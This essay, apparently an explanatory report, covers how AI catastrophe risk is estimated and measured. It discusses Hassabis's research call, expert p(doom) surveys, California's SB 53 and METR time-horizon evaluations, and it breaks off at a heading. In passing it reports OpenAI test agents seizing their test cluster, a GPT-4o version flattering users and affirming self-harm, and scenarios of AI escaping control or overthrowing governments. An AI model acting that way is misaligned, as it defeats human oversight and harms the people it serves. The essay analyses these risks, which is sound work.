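# Measuring the risks of advanced AI before acting, and scaling safety research as AGI approaches

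## The two claims and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Several companies are trying to build one. Some of their leaders think AGI could do enormous good and severe harm, and that nobody can yet say how likely the harm is. They think the right response is to do far more scientific research on the dangers while there is still time.

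Demis Hassabis gave the clearest statement of this view in July 2025. He co-founded the AI laboratory Google DeepMind and ran it until August 2026, when he became its chair and the chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). The podcast host Lex Fridman asked him for his "p(doom)", slang for the probability that advanced AI ends in catastrophe for humanity. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, he replied that he had no such number because giving one would imply a precision that does not exist. He would say only that the probability is "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". He said nobody knows how fast the systems will improve or how controllable they will be, and that the stakes are huge in both directions.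 He thought the best course was to use the scientific method to define the risks more precisely "and of course address them". As AGI comes closer, he said, this work probably needs ten times more effort than it was getting then.

A probability is negligible when a sensible person can leave it out of a decision. By calling the probability "non-negligible", Hassabis showed that he had already made a rough estimate, good enough to justify spending on research, though he refused to give a single figure. Any figure would have been hard to interpret anyway, because Fridman's question didn't specify a time period. Two people could give very different numbers without disagreeing if one answered for the next ten years and the other for the next thousand.

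### What Hassabis has asked for since

Hassabis has repeated the call for research several times and has added more requests to it over time. In February 2026, at an international AI summit in Delhi, he told the BBC that research on the threats "needs to be done urgently". In the same interview, which MyJoyOnline carried, he asked for "smart regulation" and for "robust guardrails" against the most serious dangers. The two he named were people using AI to do harm and the loss of control over systems as they become more powerful. When the BBC asked whether he could slow things down to give experts more time, he said his company was "only one player in the ecosystem".

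That spring, Hassabis spoke at Stanford University in a conversation that McDowell (2026) published in June. He said leading scientists would not agree even on a short list of checks for AI systems, because the science is unsettled and progress is running ahead of understanding. He still concluded that governments should get involved urgently, with rules that can change fast enough to follow the actual risk. He thought any rule written two years earlier would almost certainly have been the wrong one.

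Hassabis made his fullest proposal on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which called for "urgent action" and a new American standards body to test the most capable models. Industry would provide most of the money, and the federal government would oversee the body much as it oversees the private one that regulates Wall Street brokers. The body would encourage companies to give safety research enough resources, and it could coordinate a slowdown among them if the danger became serious enough. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he said he wanted it running before the end of the year. Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reported that in September he backed a call by Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, to slow the improvement of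 AI models. In October, at a conference in Dublin, he described the year's security incidents involving AI systems as "early warning shots". In NDTV's *AI Could Cause Major Security Incidents In 2 Years*, he said major incidents could follow within a couple of years unless companies and governments do more to secure the systems.

### Hazard, harm and risk

The distinction between a hazard and a risk, which everyday speech mostly ignores, matters here because researchers find hazards far easier to measure than risks.

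A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as a bottle of bleach under the kitchen sink that could poison a child. The risk is the probability of that harm in a stated period, such as the next year, together with how bad it would be. The bottle is the same hazard in any home, but the risk is much higher in the home of a two-year-old who has just learned to open cupboards than in that of a couple whose children have grown up. A chemist can learn a good deal about the hazard by analysing the bleach, but estimating the risk also requires knowing who lives in the house.

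A model's skill at finding flaws in software is a hazard, and a failed water supply is a harm it could lead to. The risk depends on that skill, who can use the model, what they want, how well the water company protects its computers and how quickly it can recover. Hassabis treats some of these risks as closer than others. In December 2025, he said in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* that attacks on energy and water systems were "probably almost already happening", though perhaps not yet with very sophisticated AI.

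A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the model can do many kinds of task. Under Hassabis's proposal, a model would count as frontier if it passed certain scores on a set of tests. The standards body would keep updating the tests, so a model that counted as frontier one year might not the next.

Safety research aims to understand or reduce the harm that AI systems could do. Testing whether a chatbot helps a novice handle a dangerous virus is one example. Capability research aims to make the systems able to do more, for instance by training the same chatbot to write longer programs. Some work serves both aims, and people disagree about how to count it. Measuring risk is only part of safety research, which also includes the search for fixes.

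### How close AGI is

How close AGI looks depends on how it is defined. Hassabis sets a demanding standard, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. According to Benjamin Larsen, who works on AI safety at the World Economic Forum, an expert council there uses a looser working definition, under which AGI is a system that can do tasks requiring human-like cognition in a range of digital settings. Larsen said in early 2026 that some systems could already do this to some extent. Hassabis thought the same systems might still lack one or two ingredients, above all the ability to come up with a new scientific question instead of answering an existing one.

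His own AGI forecast has moved quickly. In December 2025 he put AGI five to ten years away, or roughly 2030 to 2035. By May 2026, in Axios' *DeepMind CEO*, he expected it around 2030 and thought 2029 possible, and at Stanford he gave a margin of about a year either way. The late end of his range had moved about four years earlier in six months. At Davos in January 2026, he also stood by an earlier estimate of a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He finds a probability misleading only for catastrophe, which is somewhat reasonable because forecasters can extend trends in AI capabilities but have no record of past AI catastrophes to extend.

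As of December 2026, AI systems do original work at the top of some fields. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics (Cybernews, *Google’s AI prodigy drops major warning in Dublin*). Progress in biology and chemistry is slower because someone still has to run the experiments. AI also increasingly helps to build better AI. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who now runs Google DeepMind, credits this for the recent leap in its models and says people will continue to oversee the process (Business Standard, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). The systems also act on their own for long enough to cause trouble. This year, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computer cluster running the test. *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano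 and Wiblin, 2026) treats that episode as a small version of how an attempted AI takeover might go. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher and former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, expects much faster progress within a year or two, as AI takes over more of AI research.

Judgements about danger go out of date just as fast. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, appeared in February and drew on evidence from before December 2025. It concluded that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. In lectures that November, Christiano described a risk that a swarm of AI systems could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and could succeed. This is one man's view rather than a survey of the field, and he may well be wrong. But the two statements are nine months apart, and a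 careful measurement of risk can easily take that long.

### Why the two claims are separate

Hassabis's answer to Fridman makes two claims. The first is that people should measure the risks of AI better before they make large decisions about it. The second is that the effort put into safety should grow as AGI gets nearer. A person can hold either claim without the other.

A health official might want to see one careful trial of whether chatbots help novices grow dangerous viruses before she supports a law on the subject. The trial would need a laboratory, some volunteers and perhaps a year. She believes in measuring first, but that doesn't commit her to increasing the budget as AGI approaches. She may think AGI is fifty years away, or that spending should fall once the trial has produced a result.

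Christiano's view shows how the reverse can hold. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate is very rough, but it is enough for him to conclude that developers should probably slow down now, and refining it to 43% would change little. Someone who agrees with him has good reason to want more safety work each year, but most of that work could go into computer security or training methods that do not reward cheating, rather than into measuring risk.

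The two ideas can also conflict. If governments wait for good measurements, and measurement research reaches full size only when AGI is close, the results will come after many of the decisions they were meant to inform. Anyone who holds both views therefore has to want measurement research to grow early, regardless of what happens to the rest of safety research.

Hassabis did not say whether "ten times more effort" meant ten times the researchers, the money or the computing power, or whether his baseline was the whole field or the leading companies. His words fit a tenfold jump next year with no growth after it about as well as a steady increase towards AGI. He was also talking about both defining the risks and addressing them, so that number doesn't show how much of the new effort should go into measurement. The figure is probably best read as a judgement that present effort is much too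 small.

### Which act has to wait

The advice to measure before acting also leaves open which action should wait. It could be regulation, in which case companies continue to train and release models while governments wait for good enough evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who move too early may lock in measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Both sides of the dilemma concern what governments do, and companies' development of new models is treated as background.

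But building or releasing a more capable model is also an action. If those actions have to wait for measurement, the same advice has nearly the opposite effect. A company would have to hold its model back until someone had shown the risk to be acceptable, and every gap in the evidence would count against release instead of against the rule. Two people who both say "measure first" can therefore want opposite things. Christiano is close to the second position, since he wants a slowdown until developers and governments have the security, governance and risk management to stop later if they must.

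Hassabis's proposed standards body involves both kinds of waiting. Companies would hand over their frontier models for testing up to 30 days before release, so release would wait briefly for measurement. Testing would be voluntary at first, and making it compulsory would wait for evidence that the tests work. Only once they had proved "effective and robust" would the law require a model to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The proposal does not specify how good that evidence has to be or who decides, so a company that disliked the tests could argue for years that they were not yet robust.

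The 30 days also apply only to release. By then the company has built the model and may have been using it internally for months. Measurement can itself be risky. This year's incidents happened during testing, before anybody had finished measuring the risks, and in Dublin Hassabis said that new models should probably go first into "sandboxes", closed environments with no connection to the outside world. He would have preferred that building the models wait as well. At Stanford he described a shared research facility like CERN, the European physics laboratory, where the best scientists would have tested and understood each step before taking the next. AGI might then have come ten years later, he said. He blames commercial and international competition for ruling this out, since a company that takes more time over safety gives an advantage to those that do not.

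Hassabis asked in 2025 for research and mitigation together, rather than measurement first and action later. He has since also called for guardrails, testing, regulation and, if necessary, a coordinated slowdown, while saying that the science is unsettled. He has an interest in the matter, because a call for more research puts little burden on an AI company if it takes the place of rules. But his July plan would eventually bind Google's own models, which is some reason to think he is sincere. The industry has also acted before without a numerical estimate of the risk. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

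## Risks that are known but not well defined

A danger can be credible without an agreed probability when people understand how the harm could happen but not how often it would. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 could describe such a danger: a novice asks a model for help with a pathogen, gets better help than a search engine would give, and manages something that used to take years of training. Each step is believable, but the companies could not give a probability that an outsider would have to accept, because there is no record of such attacks to count and no theory that predicts them.

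### Risk and uncertainty

The best-known version of this distinction comes from the economist Frank Knight, who sorted probabilities by their source in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Some follow from the set-up, as with fair dice. Others come from counting past cases, as when an insurer works out how many houses of a certain kind burn down each year. Knight called the rest estimates. His example was a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer can study the figures and judge his chances, but he cannot find enough similar decisions to show how often such judgments turn out right. Knight used "risk" for the measurable cases and "uncertainty" for cases like the manufacturer's.

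People who write about AI mostly use "risk" both when the possible outcomes and their probabilities are known well enough to give an agreed number and when they are not. "Unquantified uncertainty" is a clearer name for the second case.

Knight thought the difference was one of degree. He also noticed that the manufacturer makes two judgements, one about how the factory will do and another about how much to trust the first. If two experts both put the chance of an AI disaster at 10%, the number alone would not show that one had studied the question for years and the other had guessed.

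### What can be missing

Sometimes the predicted event is vague. Two people can disagree about whether AI will "destabilise" a country while expecting the same things to happen.

In other cases the event is clearly defined but its probability is unknown. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from American terrorism insurance. A government programme asked insurers to imagine a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, with 100 pounds of TNT, 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium and a light wind from the south-west. The programme asked only about the losses, which insurers can estimate. Insurers could not have worked out the probability of the attack from past experience, because nothing like it had ever happened.

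The list of possible outcomes can also be incomplete. Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that people have observed, those they have only imagined and those nobody has thought of yet. An analyst who estimates the probability of each of ten known routes to disaster has still left out the unknown ones, and refining the estimates does not show how much is missing. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, see this as the main difference between AI and both nuclear power and aerospace. Engineers in those two fields can specify and bound the ways a system fails, but the possible failures of a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting are not bounded in this way.

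More research helps with each of these problems in a different way. A few people can agree on a definition for a vague event in an afternoon. Estimating a missing probability requires evidence that may take years to gather or may not exist. To fill in the incomplete list, Carpenter and colleagues propose that teams write detailed disaster stories and insurance underwriters estimate the probability and cost of each, in repeated rounds. This would uncover some of the risks nobody has thought of, but there would be no way to tell what share.

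### What a meaningful number needs

A probability is useful to someone else only if they know what event it refers to, over what period, under what conditions, and how to tell whether it happened. Most statements of p(doom) leave at least two of these unspecified.

In September 2026, the head of alignment science at Anthropic wrote on X that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% "within the next decade". His estimate is clearer than most because it specifies both an event and a period. But *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes it and then restates it as the chance of destruction by 2030, which shortens the period from ten years to about four. If the danger were spread evenly over the decade, a 10% chance would shrink to about 4%. People also define the event differently. Shendruk takes "doom" to mean extinction, while others include a future in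 which people survive but permanently lose control over their own affairs.

The conditions behind a risk estimate are harder to state. An estimate might assume that governments and companies carry on as they are, or that they respond to warnings. A reader of Hanania pointed out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that some optimistic forecasts probably already assume governments will ban or curb the technology. Using those forecasts to argue against regulation would then be circular.

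Forecasting a risk requires a clear way to tell whether the event happened. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released both models. A forecast of extinction is even harder to check, because nobody would be left to do it.

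### Loss of control and meaningful uplift

"Loss of control" can describe an AI agent that ignores a stop command for a minute, or AI systems that run the world with no way for people to regain control. The OpenAI agents that took over their test cluster this year fit only the mild meaning, so someone who says loss of control has already happened and someone who thinks it is decades away could both be right. A forecaster could use a narrower definition, such as an AI system that keeps running for 30 days before the end of 2028 on computers its developer cannot shut down, despite attempts to stop it. But this definition misses slower routes. If people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back, there may be no particular day on which they lost control.

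"Uplift" is how much access to an AI system raises a person's success at a harmful task, compared with other tools. Calling uplift "meaningful" doesn't specify which people, which task, which other tools or how large an increase. Suppose 2 out of 100 novices succeed with a search engine and 4 out of 100 with a chatbot. The success rate has doubled, but the increase is only two percentage points. That increase would matter a great deal if the task were making a virus that could kill millions, but hardly at all if it were picking a bicycle lock. Testing the chatbot can't settle whether the uplift is meaningful, because that depends on how bad the harm is and how many people would try.

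### California's definition

The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, is much more specific. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

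- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evading the control of its developer or user.

After an incident, an investigator can count the casualties and add up the damage, so a company cannot argue that 60 deaths were not a catastrophe. Evading control does not qualify without large harm, so the takeover of OpenAI's test cluster would not qualify by itself. The law also gives a partial baseline for uplift by excluding information that is publicly accessible in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained general-purpose model). A company therefore cannot excuse its own model by showing that a rival's model gives out the same recipe.

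But the definition doesn't specify a probability or a time period. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, New York's RAISE Act, while still a bill, had a narrower test that required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. California also leaves large developers to define the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, so two companies can comply with quite different limits. Jackson and colleagues similarly complain that SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act both call for risk assessments but largely leave the method undefined.

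The law omits some large harms. Fraudsters who used a model to take $10,000 from each of 200,000 people would cause $2 billion in losses, but probably not in a single incident, as the law requires. The law also exempts lawful activity by the federal government, and it ignores damage to democracy unless that damage also causes casualties or property loss. Among the harms it does cover, it puts 51 serious injuries in the same category as human extinction. This definition is reasonable for a law meant to make companies assess and report dangers, but it is a poor guide to how severe the harm could be.

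### How far the estimates diverge

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the best-known survey of AI researchers, conducted in 2023. Each participant answered one of three versions of a question about extinction. Participants gave a median answer of 5% when asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 10% when asked about the same outcome arising from human inability to control advanced AI. The second event cannot be likelier than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause that outcome. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the wording seems to have strongly affected the estimates.

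The next round was held in December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median for the general question had risen to 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Hanania reports that a quarter of the answers were 1% or lower and a quarter were 25% or higher. Only 10% of the invited researchers replied, those at frontier companies were probably underrepresented, and the answers are now two years old. Who chooses to answer can greatly affect the results. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk gave a median of about 50% to nearly the same question.

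A quick survey gives people little time to think, so the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting ordinary events such as elections (Hadshar). *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) reports the participants' estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The AI experts' median was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and three-quarters of them said 1% or less. Participants had months to persuade one another and a financial incentive to do so, but few changed their minds. Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, warned in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that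 researchers do not really know how to elicit forecasts of this kind.

Experts on the institute's newest panel, from 2026, estimated the probability of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within a five-year period. Their median probability of this happening by 2100 was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if it is rapid enough for AI to match or beat the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. For a much smaller disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the experts' median was 62% and the superforecasters' was 70%.

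*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk over the next five years. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome if nobody added new safeguards. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to this scale could move individual risks across the 10% line.

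| Event | By when | Estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel |
| Dangerous AI capabilities cause over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | late 2030 | 21.5% (mean) | Saeri and colleagues |
| AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 panel |
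| AI causes human extinction | 2100 | 3% | AI experts in the 2022 tournament, from Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | no date | 10% | December 2024 survey, from Portfolio |

Much of the spread in the table comes from differences between the events rather than disagreement among the experts. Someone quoting "the probability of an AI catastrophe" could find a respectable source for almost any number from 2% to 62%. But better definitions do not remove all the disagreement. The 2022 tournament had a clear event and a date, and the AI experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'. The two groups give similar estimates for disasters of a size that people have seen before but disagree about extinction.

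### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute later brought together 22 people from both camps for an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find where they differ. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The definition covered only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 32% and 1%. The worried group's estimate was about 170 times the sceptics' on the first question but about 30 times on the second, so part of the disagreement was about whether humanity would recover.

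According to Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, the worried participants put weight on the precedent of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones, while the sceptics thought that sweeping changes tend to be slow. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. Narayanan and Kapoor add that many of the disagreements came from differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. If so, a new test result about one model is unlikely to bring the groups into agreement. Lack of knowledge may explain more of the disagreement among ordinary AI researchers, many of whom have had little exposure to the main ideas of AI safety, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025).

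Lohn thinks a single probability also mixes up evidence with ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You can be sure of only one star, so the evidence for rolling a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so its plausibility is 4/6. If you judge only from the sides you have seen, the probability is 1/3. Lohn would have experts split their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). The probability is then

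$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

Suppose a sceptic's evidence for a catastrophe is C = 0.0005, their evidence against one is N = 0.4995, and their ignorance is I = 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.1%. A worried expert with C = 0.0005, N = 0.0015 and I = 0.998 gets 25%. Both have the same amount of evidence for a catastrophe, but the sceptic has far more evidence against one, so that is the evidence they should examine together. Lohn made these figures up as an illustration, and the method has problems. In another of his examples, two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined certainty is 32% if the rest of each answer is ignorance, but only 3% or 4% if the rest is confidence that nothing will happen. The method is more useful for finding out what people disagree about than for producing a better number.

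### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any of these extinction estimates. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

One way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe is to count similar past events, known as a reference class, as car insurers do with drivers. For AI, people have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither helps much in predicting whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Another way is to derive the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough to work out how often large ones should occur. AI catastrophe depends on technology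 and politics, for which there is no such theory.

The remaining option is to check the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overestimates every risk below that. They calculate that detecting this overestimation would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, a common way of grading forecasts, and around a trillion with the Brier score, another grading method.

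This overstates the difficulty, because they assume that the two people forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, about 100,000 questions are enough. The cautious forecaster will have said exactly 1% about a thousand times, and only about five of those events will have happened, instead of the expected ten. But this still requires a reference class of a thousand comparable rare events, and none exists for AI catastrophe. Their argument depends mostly on that lack.

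Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Logarithmic scoring also pushes estimates up, because a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinite penalty. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside the reasons estimates might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict people's freedom carry the burden of proof. They object that a government must be able to explain its decisions to the people burdened by them, and an expert's guess of 10% does little to explain a decision. They do not object in principle to giving a unique event a probability.

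### Replies

A reader's comment under the essay points out that uncertainty affects the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about something unprecedented. They recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asks whether those policies should also help if the risk is high.

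A deeper reply is that decisions imply probabilities even when nobody states them. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would halve the chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. It pays for itself if the probability of the disaster, p, satisfies

$$p \times 0.5 \times \$1\text{ trillion} > \$1\text{ billion}$$

which means any p above 0.2%. A government that looks only at these costs and turns the programme down because nobody can prove the probability is acting just as it would if it believed the figure was below 0.2%. Knight had made much the same point. He wrote that in a single isolated case it makes no practical difference whether the uncertainty is measurable, and that a judgement based on mere ignorance may decide the matter if nothing better is available.

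This reply is correct, but it does not make the experts' estimates more reliable. The government's choice shows only whether it is acting as if the probability of disaster is above or below 0.2%, and even that is unclear if it also cares about things other than money, such as the freedom to publish models. The calculation is most useful for showing when the disagreement matters. Someone who put the probability at 2% and someone who put it at 17% would both fund the programme, and only someone who put it below 0.2% would refuse, so people can agree on what to do even when their estimates are far apart. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

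## What tests of AI systems can and cannot measure

Nobody can run an experiment to find the probability of an AI catastrophe, but researchers can test the systems that might cause one. They have four main methods. A capability evaluation tests what a system can do. A time horizon summarizes the results of many such tests as the length of task a system can complete. In an uplift trial, researchers give an AI system to some people but not others and compare how well the two groups do at work related to a dangerous task. A propensity test measures how often a system misbehaves when given the chance.

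All of these measure hazards, or parts of them, so a test score is not yet a probability of harm.

### Capability evaluations

A capability evaluation is usually a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has used these and other methods to study more than 30 frontier systems, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes results on hacking, chemistry and biology. Some capability scores are alarming. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that frontier models have outperformed PhD-level experts at helping with virology laboratory protocols. In that document, published in July, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of leading AI companies and government institutes, set out what they think the field should study next.

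Validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing it is used to judge. A written virology test may be a valid measure of what a model knows about virology, but it is much less valid for judging whether a novice using that model could make a virus, because the novice also has to ask the right questions, notice wrong answers and do the lab work.

Tests give stronger evidence that a model can do something than that it can't. A model that fails to break into a test network might have succeeded if the testers had written a better prompt, provided a useful tool or continued for longer. The worst behaviour that testers find is therefore only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Developers try to raise this bound by testing versions of a model without the training that makes it refuse requests, or by giving it more tools, but they still miss harmful behaviour. OpenAI's tests did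 not catch that a version of GPT-4o released in April 2025 flattered users so much that it affirmed some people's unhealthy behaviour, including self-harm. Casper and Mindermann conclude that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability.

According to *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) can usually show that one model is better than another, but not how much better. A rise from 40% to 60% might be trivial, or it might mean the model can now do the one step that had stopped it from finishing an attack. This makes it hard to measure how fast a danger is growing.

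### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, tries to get around this problem by measuring tasks by how long they take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that an AI agent is expected to complete half the time. Because the horizon is based on the human's time, an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes.

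METR first pays people to do the tasks and times them. It then runs each model about eight times on each task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours will succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes.

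The relevant figure depends on the harm. A hospital that wants an agent to manage drug orders would need a success rate far above 99%, but a criminal who can launch the same attack on a thousand companies would accept a rate of 50%, or even 5%.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's latest results. It found that time horizons on METR's tasks, most of which involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, the horizon would grow about tenfold. The best public models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimisation tasks, they usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

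METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement, and they did worse. It asked them to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

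This unevenness probably arises because companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all mostly about programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check. Tests have the same bias, because tasks that a computer can mark are also the easiest to put in a test.

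#### How well the horizons match real work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's original benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers or threaten lives. A computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, and very few penalize mistakes or require the model to use a scarce resource well. METR itself listed these differences from real work. Witkin adds that METR's human completion times came from a small, unrepresentative group.

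AI companies have begun to publish figures that help test this criticism. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents finish real research tasks on their own. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

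In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used OpenAI's data and similar data from Google to calculate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. He got about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear or impossible requests, and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark give figures 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap arises because METR timed generally skilled programmers, and someone who already knows the software might do the same job up to ten times faster. The rest probably comes from real work being messier than benchmark tasks.

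Witkin is right that a 27-hour horizon does not mean an agent can take over three days of an employee's job. But his stronger claim looks wrong, because success on OpenAI's real tasks doubled in seven months. The benchmark overstates what agents can do, though both it and the real tasks show improvement.

### Why better models are harder to measure

A test stops working when a model passes nearly all of it. Estimating a 50% horizon requires some tasks that the model usually fails, and METR was running out of them at the start of 2026. Most of the original tasks had taken people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, or from most of a day's work to more than a week's. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated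 AI capabilities (again)* that the benchmark had few very long tasks and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person.

Longer tasks help, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each. If two people do each task, METR would have to pay for 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than $1 million before anyone has tested a model. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, models would go from usually failing such tasks to usually passing them within a few months.

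More money won't solve every problem with testing. When a model does better work than the people available to test it, how long they take on a task is no longer a good measure of the model's ability, and the grades they give its work are no longer reliable. Open-ended work is slow to judge in any case. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was good, and by then the developer has replaced the model that chose it.

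Results also depend increasingly on the set-up. A chatbot answering a multiple-choice question will do about as well in different laboratories, but an agent that works for hours with a web browser, a memory and a team of other agents may fail with one set of tools and succeed with another. Casper and Mindermann therefore want every evaluation report to describe the exact version, tools, instructions and scoring rules.

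### A trial with 153 novices

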